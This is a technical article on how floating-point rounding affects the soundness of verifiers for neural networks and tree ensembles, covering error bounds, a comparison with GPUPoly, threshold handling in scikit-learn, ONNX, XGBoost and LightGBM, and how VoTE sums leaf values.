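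## What it costs a neural network verifier to account for rounding

A verifier that allows for rounding has to turn down inputs whose margins are too small to cover the allowance, so it issues fewer certificates. How many fewer depends on how tightly it can bound the rounding error. Murray's certifier replaces the allowance 2E with two separate bounds and certifies an input x only if

computed margin at x > L_j·ε + E_x + E_region for every competing class j.

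E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_region bounds it at every input within ε of x. Older rounding-aware verifiers, such as DeepPoly, widen their bounds slightly at every operation instead. In float64 neither method loses any certificates on the networks Murray tested, but in float32 the difference between them is large.

### Bounding the error layer by layer

The certifier works through the network from the first layer to the last and keeps two numbers for each layer. The radius r bounds the length of the layer's output, treated as a vector, in real arithmetic. The deviation D bounds the distance between that output and the one the deployed program computes. Both bounds hold for every input within ε of x. They start at

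r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0,

because the program reads its input without rounding it.

Suppose the next layer has weights W and biases b, and each of its neurons reads n numbers. Multiplying by W stretches a vector by at most ‖W‖, the biases add at most ‖b‖, and ReLU never makes a vector longer, so

new r = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖.

For the deviation, let A be the spectral norm of W after removing all its minus signs, and let κ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, which is roughly (n + 1)·u. Leaving out a minute term for results extremely close to zero,

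new D = (‖W‖ + κ·A)·D + κ·A·r + u·‖b‖.

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the other two add this layer's own error. The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative products can cancel in a sum while their rounding errors add up.

In the last layer only the difference between two scores matters. If A_j is the length of the vector |w_top| + |w_j|, the error in the margin is at most

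E = (‖w_top − w_j‖ + κ·A_j)·D + κ·A_j·r + u·(|b_top| + |b_j|).

The program computes the two scores separately, so their errors may not cancel even where the weights are the same. The certifier does the whole calculation twice, starting from r = ‖x‖ to get E_x and from r = ‖x‖ + ε to get E_region.

These formulas fail if any result overflows, meaning that it is too large for the number format. Before moving to the next layer, the certifier therefore checks for every neuron, with weights w and bias b, that

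(1 + u)^n·‖w‖·(r + D) + |b| < the largest number in the format,

again leaving out a minute term. It also checks that no single product can be too large. The check on one layer uses the deviation from the layer before, and the layer's own deviation is valid only if the check succeeds, so the two calculations alternate. In float32 the limit is about 3.4 × 10^38, and all of Murray's networks stayed well below it.

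### A one-layer example

Suppose a network has two inputs, no hidden layers and the scores 3·x_1 and 4·x_2. At x = (1, 0.5) the scores are 3 and 2, so the margin is 1. The difference between the two rows of weights, (3, −4), has length 5, so L is 5. For ε = 0.1, the ordinary Lipschitz check requires a margin above 0.5.

With only one layer, D is 0. There are two inputs, so κ is about 3u, and |w_top| + |w_j| is (3, 4), which also has length 5. The length of x is about 1.118. In float32 this gives

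E_x ≈ 3u·5·1.118 ≈ 0.0000010
E_region ≈ 3u·5·1.218 ≈ 0.0000011.

The check becomes 1 > 0.5000021 and still succeeds. The allowance reduces the largest radius the certifier can certify from just under 0.2 to about 0.1999996.

Adding a bias of 20,000,000 to both scores leaves the margin unchanged at every input in real arithmetic, but float32 numbers of this size are 2 apart. At the input (0.95, 0.57), which is less than 0.1 from x, the exact scores are 20,000,002.85 and 20,000,002.28. Both round to 20,000,002, so the program computes a tie between the classes.

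The ordinary check still certifies x, because L does not depend on the biases. In the new check, the term u·(|b_top| + |b_j|) is about 2.4 and enters both E_x and E_region, so the computed margin must exceed about 5.3. The margin is 2, so the certifier does not certify x. When Murray ran it on the three networks with huge cancelling biases, it also certified nothing at the usual radii, and it rejected every certificate that the counterexample searches had refuted.

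### Summation orders, hardware and unverified code

The bound for a sum of products holds for every summation order, so a certificate remains true if the batch size or the number of processor cores changes the order, as long as the program still rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point number. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the machine-checked version assumes that the program adds the products one after another. The bound for other orders relies on a standard textbook result.

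Some programs also "flush to zero", meaning they replace results extremely close to zero with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. An appendix extends the theory to such programs by enlarging the tiny terms, which remain negligible in float32. Rocq has not checked this extension either. For the experiments, Murray avoided the problem by running the networks in NumPy, one operation at a time.

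The theory does not cover fused operators, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators, so it excludes much of the variation on recent GPUs, including TensorFloat-32 and the Tensor Cores that add several terms in one step. Winograd's algorithm does not compute a plain sum of products, so it would need its own error bound. The theory also excludes activation functions that round, such as sigmoid and tanh. Murray expects supporting these to add one more term to the bound.

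The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved that it follows the theorems. A missing term in the code could produce false certificates, as programming errors did in the first Lipschitz-based certifier. On three image networks, the part that works in real arithmetic gives exactly the same results as Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. For the part that handles rounding, users have to rely on Murray's audit and on the certifier's rejection of known counterexamples. Murray used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the Python code, and Rocq checks only the proofs.

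### Why CIFAR-10 loses more than half its certificates

Murray tested six networks in float32. On MNIST, the share of test images certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% when the verifier accounted for rounding. The share fell by 1.2 to 6.1 percentage points for four other networks, and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10.

The loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the length of the inputs relative to ε, not from the size of the network. Murray trained a network with the same hidden layers on EMNIST-ByClass, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and it lost only 1.16 points. The rounding allowance grows with the length of x, whereas L·ε grows with ε. The starting radius, ‖x‖ + ε, averages 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST-ByClass. The average rounding allowance is 1.09 times the average L·ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST-ByClass. A typical CIFAR-10 image therefore needs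 about twice the margin it would need in real arithmetic.

Much of the allowance covers errors that never occur, because the layers rarely all stretch a real input as much as their spectral norms permit. Before deployment, a developer can run the same network on x in float64 and replace D with the distance between the float32 and float64 outputs of the last hidden layer plus a very small bound on the float64 run's own error.

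A measurement at x says nothing directly about the rest of the region, but it can still shorten the radii. For each layer, the certifier takes the length of the float64 output at x and adds the most that this output can change within ε:

r = ‖float64 output at x‖ + ε·(product of the spectral norms so far) + a very small error bound.

With both measurements, the certified share on CIFAR-10 rises from 18.90% to 32.95%. On HIGGS, a set of 500,000 test cases from particle physics, it rises from 76.76% to 81.62%, compared with 82.88% in real arithmetic. On HIGGS, accounting for rounding also lowers the certified share more when the layers are wider. When Murray increased the width from 128 neurons to 1,024, the reduction grew from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points without the measurements, but was at most 1.4 points with them.

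Murray computes the spectral norms by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding error, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network. Computing them in exact fractions would take tens of hours for the first layer alone. Once the norms are computed, the certifier takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop.

The method certifies nothing in float16. For a neuron with 784 inputs, κ is about 0.00005 in float32 but 0.47 in float16, so the float16 bound allows an error almost half as large as the products. The first layer for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so n·u is 1.5, and the certifier rejects the network.

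### Widening the bounds at every operation

ERAN's verifiers DeepZ and DeepPoly build the allowance for rounding into bound propagation. DeepZ adds its error terms at each layer. DeepPoly gives each neuron a formula in terms of the neurons in the previous layer. To bound a score, it replaces each neuron in the score's formula with that neuron's formula, and repeats this until only inputs remain. Each replacement multiplies the formula's coefficients by a layer's weights and adds up the products.

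GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, stores each coefficient as an interval. It rounds the lower ends down and the upper ends up to account for rounding in the verifier. To account for rounding in the network as well, it widens each product by one more floating-point number at each end before adding it to the total.

Each of these steps is tiny, but the next replacement multiplies the widened intervals by another layer's weights, and the widths cannot cancel. An extreme example is a layer of 128 neurons with 128 inputs each, where every weight is 1/√128 or −1/√128 and the signs are such that the layer only rotates or reflects vectors. An error vector keeps its length through this layer, but in interval arithmetic each output's width is the sum of 128 input widths divided by √128. The widths therefore grow by a factor of about 11.3 per layer, and by 128^4, or about 268 million, over eight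 such layers.

If the widths start at u, they end at about 16 in float32, which would make almost any bound useless, and at about 0.00000003 in float64, which is harmless. Murray's certifier also uses the absolute values of the weights, but mainly to bound the rounding errors that arise within a layer. It multiplies the error from earlier layers by little more than the spectral norm, which is 1 in this example.

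### The comparison with GPUPoly

Murray compared the two methods on five image networks by verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding.

GPUPoly has a mode for programs that run in float32, but in that mode it also does its own calculations in float32, which loosens its bounds further. To separate the effect of the program's rounding from that of GPUPoly's own, Murray built a modified version, the comparator, which calculates in float64 and widens each product by the float32 rounding error. The comparator is not sound for float32 programs, because it accounts for rounding in additions only at float64 precision and ignores the rounding of the input. Murray chose this design to favor GPUPoly.

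| Network | Lipschitz check, real arithmetic | Lipschitz check with measurements, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly comparator, float32 | GPUPoly as shipped, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
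| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

Allowing for rounding has very little effect on either method on MNIST. The comparator loses 0.36 points, and even GPUPoly's float32 mode keeps most of its certificates. On CIFAR-10 the order of the two methods reverses, and GPUPoly certifies more in real arithmetic because its bounds are tighter on this network. In float32, the comparator loses over nine-tenths of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost all of it on EMNIST-Balanced, a 47-class version of the EMNIST character set.

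GPUPoly also had the easier task of verifying a smaller region. It measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, so Murray gave it a region that fits inside the Euclidean one. For MNIST, a Euclidean ε of 0.3 became a limit of 0.0107 per pixel.

However, all five networks were trained to keep L small, which suits the Lipschitz check, so the table does not show which method is better in general. It does show that the same rounding errors can make one verifier lose almost none of its certificates and another lose nearly all of them.

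GPUPoly was slower too. The comparator needed between 92 and 547 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A10 GPU.

### ERAN's failures in the deployment tests

Murray knows of no public verifier other than ERAN that is floating-point sound and has handled networks of this size. Yet ERAN's DeepPoly and DeepZ were among the verifiers that falsely certified the digit classifiers that Szász and colleagues had altered. The two studies make different assumptions about the deployed program.

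Murray assumes that the verifier is given the program's number format. A float64 certificate does not cover a program that runs in float32, so the float64 versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ missed the network that goes wrong only in float32. This is a serious problem for a user who doesn't know which format the program will use, but it does not contradict Murray's description.

The evidence on summation order is harder to reconcile. Murray reports that GPUPoly's developers say its certificates hold for any order, and assumes this is true. But DeepPoly and DeepZ both missed the problem in Szász and colleagues' Order3 network, where 512 ones can be lost to rounding when a program adds them to a huge number ω.

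Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but its allowance for rounding also looks too small. Moving the product that equals ω outwards by one floating-point number lowers the bound by only 1 or 2, but adding the numbers in an unfavourable order loses all 512 ones. It seems safe to call ERAN floating-point sound only if the program adds its numbers in the same order as the verifier.

Murray's formula does not have this weakness. The Order3 neuron has 513 inputs, all equal to 1, so κ is about 514u and r is about 22.6. In float64, the allowance for this neuron is about 11,600, far more than the 512 that rounding can remove.

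### Other ways to account for rounding

FMIPVerify, introduced in 2024, extends the mixed-integer approach to floating-point networks by enclosing rounded values in intervals of real numbers. Murray notes that its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of those in the comparison above.

Another option is to translate the network into C and check it with a general software verifier. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers, which on average gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and incorrect verdicts on 3%. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the 216,000 in Murray's smallest.

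Mathematical functions such as tanh also cause trouble, because their exact results in C depend on the library. Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, but this hardly helped. They also report that most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released, so the current scores may become outdated.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, which Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a solver called JET. JET encloses every value in an interval, rounding the bounds outward, and splits the input region into smaller and smaller boxes. It discards a box if the intervals rule out a counterexample there, and otherwise tests the box's midpoint.

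Tsao and Talbot ran JET and four established verifiers on nine small problems from VNN-COMP 2025, with a limit of five minutes each. JET found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on the other seven. α,β-CROWN declared one of those two networks safe on both CPU and GPU, and the other safe on the CPU. The GPU version of PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, declared both safe.

Tsao and Talbot switched off the verifiers' built-in searches for counterexamples. With its searches on, α,β-CROWN had answered every problem of this kind correctly in the competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but their test does not rule out ordinary programming errors.

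PyRAT's CPU version rounds outwards, but it solved only one of the nine problems in time because switching the processor's rounding mode is slow. Its GPU version uses PyTorch, which does not let programs choose the rounding mode.

JET's intervals safely enclose the results of the real-arithmetic model, but they may not contain the deployed program's results if the program adds its numbers in a different order.

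Developers can also avoid floating-point arithmetic in the network itself, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of one fixed step, so adding them is exact in any order unless the total overflows. A verifier then only has to model the places where the program rescales a result and drops its last digits. This simplifies verification but can make the network less accurate. Szász notes that many studies have found considerable losses of accuracy in networks converted to lower precision.

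The same slides, dated February 2026, announce two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, meant to handle changes in the summation order. Szász reports that only these two can bound the outputs of the altered networks and says the work is being prepared for publication. No paper about them appears to have come out by early December 2026, so there are no figures yet for their overhead.

Many researchers still verify only the real-arithmetic model, and some say so. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, certify a family of networks that read long sequences one token at a time. They write that their certificates do not apply "to a deployed float32 network". They recheck most of the certificates with outward rounding, which protects against rounding in the verifier and adds little overhead.

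### Tolerance and incentives in the verification competition

Competition results depend on how the organisers treat small numerical differences. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers ignored the outputs that tools reported for their counterexamples and recomputed them with ONNX Runtime. Strict scoring and scoring with a tolerance produced the same ranking, except that the verifiers NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for stating properties, cannot specify which number format a problem refers to.

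PyRAT came third, and its developers describe it as floating-point sound. Murray lists five of the other six ranked tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum) among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

The scoring gives developers little reason to change this. A correct certificate earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so certifying doubtful regions gains points on average as long as fewer than one in 16 of those certificates turn out to be wrong. The penalty also applies only if another tool finds a counterexample. Murray's standard mode gave up 2,722 CIFAR-10 certificates to account for rounding, though a search among ordinary images had not refuted any of them. In the competition, its developer would have lost 10 points for each certificate given up.

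## Threshold comparisons in decision trees and a conversion from scikit-learn to ONNX

The false certificates for neural networks came mostly from rounded sums and products. A decision tree that compares its raw inputs with thresholds computes no sums or products on the way to a leaf, so the deployed tree takes the same path as the tree in real arithmetic. The paths can differ if a program alters an input or a threshold before comparing them, and widely used libraries do both.

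### Why comparisons are exact

Comparing two finite floating-point numbers involves no rounding, because the result is either true or false. Each number has one exact value, and the IEEE 754 standard requires the processor to evaluate a ≤ b correctly for those values. This also holds if a is in float32 and b is in float64, because every float32 number is also a float64 number.

Like a decision tree's threshold comparison, a ReLU's comparison with zero is exact, but the ReLU compares a sum that the program has already rounded, while the tree compares an input feature directly.

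An error before the comparison can change a tree's output more than a network's. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float*, a tutorial for developers who convert models, explains that a small input error has a limited effect on a continuous function but not on a tree, whose output jumps at every threshold. If a tree returns 1000 for x ≤ 1 and −1000 otherwise, an error of 10^-9 in x can change the output by 2000. Requiring a margin above 2E protects a network but not a tree, because the margin may be large on both sides of the jump.

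### How scikit-learn compares a feature with a threshold

The decision trees and random forests in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, round each feature to float32 but keep their thresholds in float64. A node with threshold t therefore tests

round32(x) ≤ t,

where round32 means rounding to the nearest float32 number. The library's 2026 source code still works this way.

ONNX assumes that both sides of a comparison have the same type, but scikit-learn's decision trees compare values of different types. In *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), the developer of the converter from scikit-learn to ONNX recalls assuming that scikit-learn used float64 throughout. The developer noticed the mixed comparison only when rereading the source code, after other explanations for the discrepancies had failed. The developer adds that mixing the types makes sense because it saves memory.

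The obvious conversion rounds each threshold to the nearest float32 number. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*, a notebook on the same problem, tried this on 40,000 pairs of a feature value x and a threshold t, all within 0.0000004 of 1. The converted test disagreed with scikit-learn's on 5.75% of them. The rate in a real tree would usually be far lower, because these values are all within a few float32 steps of each other.

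### A false certificate at the edge of a region

Suppose a tree has the single test x ≤ 1 and returns A on the left branch and B on the right. A user asks a verifier to check that the tree returns B for every x from 1 + 10^-9 to 2. In real arithmetic all these numbers are above 1, so the verifier sends the whole region to the right branch and certifies that the tree returns B.

The float32 number closest to 1 + 10^-9 is 1. If the program receives 1 + 10^-9 in float64, scikit-learn rounds it to 1, takes the left branch and returns A. The certificate therefore holds for the real-arithmetic model but not for the deployed one. The same happens for every float64 number above 1 and up to 1 + 2^-24, or about 1.00000006. But if the program receives only float32 inputs, none of these numbers can reach it, and the certificate also holds for the deployed model.

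This error occurs only when a region ends extremely close to a threshold. If the region had run from 0.9 to 2, the verifier would have considered both branches. For any x, the deployed tree takes the path that the real-arithmetic tree takes for round32(x), which is at most half a float32 step from x.

A verifier can therefore prevent the error by first rounding the ends of the region to float32. Rounding is monotone, so if x lies between a and b, then round32(x) lies between round32(a) and round32(b). In the example, the region becomes 1 to 2, which includes an input that goes left, so the verifier no longer certifies the region. This adds two roundings per feature.

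### Rounding thresholds in the right direction

If the inputs are float32 numbers, a converter can store the thresholds in float32 without changing any decision, provided it rounds each one in the right direction.

- For x ≤ t, round t down to t′, the largest float32 number that is not above t. If x ≤ t, then x is one of the float32 numbers not above t, so x ≤ t′. If x ≤ t′, then x ≤ t because t′ ≤ t.
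- For x < t, round t up to t″, the smallest float32 number that is not below t. If x < t, then x < t″ because t ≤ t″. If x < t″, then x cannot be t or more, because t″ is the smallest float32 number that is.

"Down" means towards minus infinity, so a negative threshold moves away from zero.

Rounding to nearest can change the result of a comparison when it rounds the threshold up. For example, if x = 1 and t = 1 − 10^-8, the original test x ≤ t fails, but t rounds to 1 and the converted test succeeds. Rounding t down gives about 0.99999994, and the test still fails. Rounding down for tests of the form x ≤ t reduced the notebook's disagreements from 5.75% to zero, and there were none in similar grids around −1, 10 and 10^20. The converter uses this rule.

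Rounding the thresholds down also helps a verifier that works with real numbers. If two trees have thresholds of 1 and 1 + 10^-9, the gap between them contains real numbers but no float32 numbers, so the verifier might report a counterexample that the deployed program could never receive. Rounding makes both thresholds 1 and removes the gap. Any range of inputs that remains between two thresholds includes its upper end, which is a float32 number. If the ends of the region are also float32 numbers, the verifier covers exactly the combinations of leaves that the deployed program can reach.

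A different rule applies if the converted program compares float64 inputs without rounding them. Leaving t unchanged then gave a disagreement of 3.1% on the notebook's grid. The correct threshold is the largest float64 number that scikit-learn would send left, which is 1 + 2^-24 for t = 1. This threshold works because rounding is monotone, so if scikit-learn sends x left, it also sends every smaller number left. The notebook finds the threshold by binary search, and using it again reduces the disagreements to zero.

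### Scaling features before the tree

Many models scale their features first. A standard scaler subtracts the feature's mean m and divides by its standard deviation s, so the tree compares a rounded result with its threshold. Two programs may also scale differently. scikit-learn divides by s, while the default ONNX conversion multiplies by 1/s. In float32,

41 / 41 = 1
41·(1/41) = 0.99999994,

because the second program rounds 1/41 before multiplying. If the next test is whether the scaled feature is below 1, the two programs take different branches.

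An example in ONNX's tutorial, "built to fail", generates 10,000 rows with ten features, multiplies the features by different powers of two, truncates them to integers, and trains a scaler followed by a tree of depth 10. After conversion, the model's predictions differed from scikit-learn's by up to 191.14, and the largest relative difference was 4.3 times the original prediction. Rounding the scaler's output to float32 in scikit-learn made no difference. When both programs scaled in float64 and rounded to float32 once, just before the tree, the largest difference fell to 0.00002, so the error came from the scaler rather than the tree's comparisons.

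In a similar example, ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* reports a difference of 322.39, which the same remedy reduced to 0.00003.

Whole-number features make these failures likely, probably because scikit-learn puts each threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. Deep in a tree, few rows remain, so a feature's neighbouring values may be 0 and 2, which puts the threshold at the scaled value of 1. In real arithmetic, a new row with the value 1 would equal the threshold exactly, so rounding decides which branch it takes. This would explain why, in *Discrepencies with ONNX*, a notebook with nearly the same set-up, the error disappeared when the tree was shallower and when the features were not whole numbers. The error also disappeared without the scaler, because the thresholds were then whole numbers or halves, which float32 represents exactly.

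The same notebook shows how closely two programs have to match. It compares the predictions from three ways of scaling in ONNX with scikit-learn's predictions for the same whole numbers, supplied once in float32 and once in float64.

| Scaling in the ONNX model | Largest difference, scikit-learn given float32 | Largest difference, scikit-learn given float64 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1/s in float32 | 133.6 | 161.1 |
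| Divide by s in float32 | 161.1 | 158.0 |
| Divide by s in float64, then round to float32 | 161.1 | 0.00003 |

Replacing the multiplication with a division was not enough to make the ONNX model match scikit-learn, because the number format also mattered. Scikit-learn itself gave different predictions for one row depending on the input format, −203.4 for float32 and −364.6 for float64, although both formats represent the row's values exactly. A certificate for such a model has to specify the format of the input array.

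Another remedy in the notebook is to convert the scaler first and train the tree on the converted scaler's output. This reduced the largest difference to 0.00003, and the model fitted the test data about as well as before.

A scaler is much easier to verify than a network layer because it treats each feature separately. Subtracting a constant, dividing by a positive constant and rounding all preserve order. The verifier can therefore run the deployed scaler on the two ends of a feature's range, and every scaled value the program computes for that range will lie between the two results, so no error bound is needed. If the preprocessing combines several features, for example in a weighted sum, rounding depends on all of them, and the verifier needs interval arithmetic or an error bound, as it does for a network.

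### XGBoost, LightGBM and exported thresholds

Gradient boosting libraries choose different formats:

| Library | Test | Features | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (trees and random forests) | x ≤ t | float32 | float64 |
| XGBoost | x < t | float32 | float32 |
| LightGBM | x ≤ t | float64 | float64 |

XGBoost's comparisons are exact once the features are in float32, but a verifier that reads an exported model has to apply the same rounding. Stevenson, in *XGBoost from JSON*, illustrates this with a tree that has a single split on dates written as integers. The exported threshold is 20180132. In float64, 20180131 is below the threshold, so a program goes left, to a leaf value of 0.514. Float32 cannot represent odd integers of this size, so XGBoost rounds 20180131 to 20180132 and goes right, to a leaf value of −0.327.

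Half of the 18 training rows have this date. It is an ordinary input, unlike 1 + 10^-9, and a verifier that did not round it would use the wrong leaf. The same can happen with any feature that contains whole numbers above 2^24 (about 16.8 million), such as timestamps and account numbers.

The exported tree also evidently lacks a starting score that XGBoost adds to the leaf values and that a verifier needs. In the example, XGBoost's own scores are all about 0.693 lower than the leaf values. This difference of −0.693 is the log-odds of the training labels, a third of which are positive.

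Exporting a threshold as a short decimal can also change its value. *Float precision at split boundaries*, from the documentation of the R package tidypredict, gives an example from Cubist, a rule-learning library. The package turns models into formulas and database queries. In the example, one rule applies if a feature is above 6.2259998 and another if it is not. The threshold comes from a training value of 6.226, which Cubist stores in float32 as about 6.22599983. Cubist rounds an input of 6.226 to the same number, so the input is not above the threshold and the second rule applies. A database that compares 6.226 with the exported decimal in float64 applies the first rule.

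Rounding only the input would not help here, because 6.22599983 is also above 6.2259998. The reader also has to round the exported threshold to float32, which recovers the original number. Stevenson gives the same advice for XGBoost. According to tidypredict, data points rarely fall exactly on a boundary, so most predictions are unaffected. However, at least some rows in its example do fall on a boundary, because three of the four thresholds are rounded training values.

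tidypredict's documentation lists LightGBM's thresholds as 32-bit, but ONNX's *Convert a pipeline with a LightGBM regressor* describes the library as implemented in float64. Measurements in *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* support the second account. When the converted models ran in float64 instead of float32, the largest difference from LightGBM's own predictions fell from 0.0013 to 0.00005. For XGBoost, the largest difference from its own predictions rose from 0.0001 to 0.0016. The target values ranged up to about 5,700, so most of these differences probably come from rounding in the outputs rather than from wrong branches.

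Some LightGBM models take wrong branches after conversion to ONNX. msnilsen (2025), in *convert_lightgbm incorrectly saves onnx format*, reported a model whose predictions changed on export, although an XGBoost model trained on the same data kept its predictions. A maintainer reproduced the problem with a very simple tree and attributed it to float64 values close to a threshold, which can cross the threshold when rounded to float32. No choice of float32 thresholds can fix every such case, because two float64 inputs on opposite sides of a threshold may round to the same float32 number, and the converted tree must then send both down the same branch.

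### What current versions of ONNX support

ONNX added fields for float64 thresholds in version 3 of its machine-learning operators, but its tutorial is out of date and still states that the tree operator accepts only float32 thresholds. Version 5 introduced the TreeEnsemble operator, which is defined for float16, float32 and float64 inputs. *Implementation of TreeEnsemble ai.onnx.ml==5* added a CPU version for float32 and float64 to ONNX Runtime, the program commonly used to run ONNX files.

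A model benefits from the new operator, TreeEnsemble, only if the converter uses it. ONNX (2026) released version 1.20.0 of skl2onnx, the scikit-learn converter, on 30 January 2026. A year earlier, its maintainer had said that the switch to TreeEnsemble still had to be done, and the release notes for version 1.19.1 do not mention it. Another converter, yobx, uses TreeEnsemble when the user selects version 5, but its predictions are still in float32. A user who needs a certificate for a converted tree should therefore check which operator and number format the exported file uses.

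Float64 thresholds alone would not reproduce scikit-learn's behaviour, because scikit-learn rounds inputs to float32 before comparing them, whereas ONNX compares float64 inputs unrounded. The converter can add a step that rounds the inputs to float32 and then converts them back to float64. The conversion back is exact.

Discrepancies also appear in models that were not designed to produce them. In *Discrepancies between ONNX and sklearn probabilities with isotonic CalibratedClassifierCV*, cja-halfspace (2025) converted a random forest and a calibration step that adjusts its probabilities. On 400,000 synthetic data points, 1.12% of the probabilities differed noticeably between scikit-learn and ONNX, by up to 0.0126. The maintainer suspected that the float32 trees were the cause and expected TreeEnsemble to solve the problem.

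That diagnosis is uncertain, because the inputs were already in float32, so rounding the thresholds down would preserve every path. The calibration step may have enlarged small rounding errors in the forest's average, since the function it fits can be very steep in places.

Microsoft's Hummingbird has the same problem as ONNX. It turns trees into tensor operations for libraries such as PyTorch and uses float32 by default. Its developers added a float64 option in *Fix several numerical precision issues in tree-based models*, noting that some models otherwise lose precision.

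### Missing values

Programs usually represent a missing value as "not a number" (NaN), and both x ≤ t and x > t are false when x is NaN. A converter that replaces x ≤ t with x > t and swaps the branches therefore preserves the path of every finite input but sends missing values to the opposite branch.

Tree libraries store which branch missing values should take. scikit-learn stores this in each node, and XGBoost's exported trees have a branch labeled "missing" for each test. ONNX's TreeEnsemble has an optional setting for this. If a converter leaves it out, NaN follows the branch for a false test, which may not be the one the original model used.

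A region of real numbers does not contain NaN, so an ordinary robustness certificate does not apply to inputs with missing values. A verifier can cover these inputs by treating "missing" as one extra value of a feature and following the direction each node stores for it, which requires no arithmetic.

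## Adding up leaf values and how the verifier VoTE handles it

Once every tree in an ensemble has reached the right leaf, rounding errors can arise only when the program combines the leaf values. VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) accounts for this rounding by doing the same additions as the library that runs the model. This is practical because an ensemble's output is constant over whole boxes of inputs, so one calculation covers every input in a box. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented the first version of VoTE, then called VoRF, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*.

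### One calculation per box

VoTE starts with a box that contains all the inputs in question and a total of zero for each class. It splits the box along the first tree's thresholds, which gives one smaller box per leaf, and adds each leaf's values to the totals for its box. It repeats this for each remaining tree, discarding any empty boxes. For a random forest, it then divides the totals by the number of trees.

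Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani illustrate this with two trees and one input x. The first tree returns 0 if x ≤ 0 and 1 otherwise. The second returns 2 if x ≤ 5 and 3 otherwise. One of the four pairs of leaves is impossible, because x cannot be both at most 0 and above 5. The other three pairs give three boxes, with averages of 1, 1.5 and 2.

In the worst case, B trees of depth d produce 2^(d·B) boxes. VoRF took about an hour and a half to check robustness around 3,000 test inputs for a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 that predicts collisions between two vehicles from six inputs. For a digit classifier with only five trees of depth 10, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped VoRF after 72 hours, when it still had not listed all the boxes.

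Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes a later version of VoTE that avoids most of the splitting. It first bounds what the remaining trees can add to a box's total. If these bounds are enough to decide whether the property holds for the box, VoTE stops splitting it. Otherwise, it splits the box on the next tree. For a collision forest with 25 trees of depth 10, this cut the verification time from 285 seconds to 1 second.

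All inputs in a final box reach the same leaves, so the program adds the same constants for each. If VoTE adds those constants in the same format and order, its total equals the program's output to the last bit. VoTE is then sound for the deployed model, and complete except for boxes that contain real numbers but no number the program can receive. A network verifier cannot reproduce the outputs for a whole box with one calculation, because nearly every input produces different products and rounding errors.

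### Copying the library's formula

In a short passage on computational accuracy, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that VoRF and the program it verifies must use the same floating-point precision and the same formula for the average. VoRF adds the leaf values and then divides by the number of trees, as scikit-learn does. Another library might divide each leaf value first and then add the results, which gives the same average in real arithmetic but not always in floating-point arithmetic.

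Suppose ten trees all give some class a probability of 1. The sum is 10, and dividing by 10 gives exactly 1. If a program divides first, it has to add ten copies of 0.1, which no binary format can represent exactly. Adding them from left to right gives 1.0000001 in float32 and 0.9999999999999999 in float64. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verify, among other properties, that every probability lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that divides last would certify this property even for a float32 program that divides first and therefore violates it.

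VoRF also has a fast check that bounds the average by the smallest and largest leaf values in the forest instead of following the library's formula. In real arithmetic an average always lies between these two values, but a rounded average may not. If ten trees each return 0.1, a float64 program gets a sum of 0.9999999999999999 and an average of 0.09999999999999999, which is below every leaf value. The fast check would therefore wrongly certify that the output is at least 0.1.

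The error is one float64 step, and it matters only if the property's limit equals a leaf value. The check is correct for the limits 0 and 1 because sums of zeros and ones are exact. The verifier can correct the check for other limits by adding the smallest leaf value ten times and dividing by 10, exactly as the program does.

### Which number format scikit-learn uses

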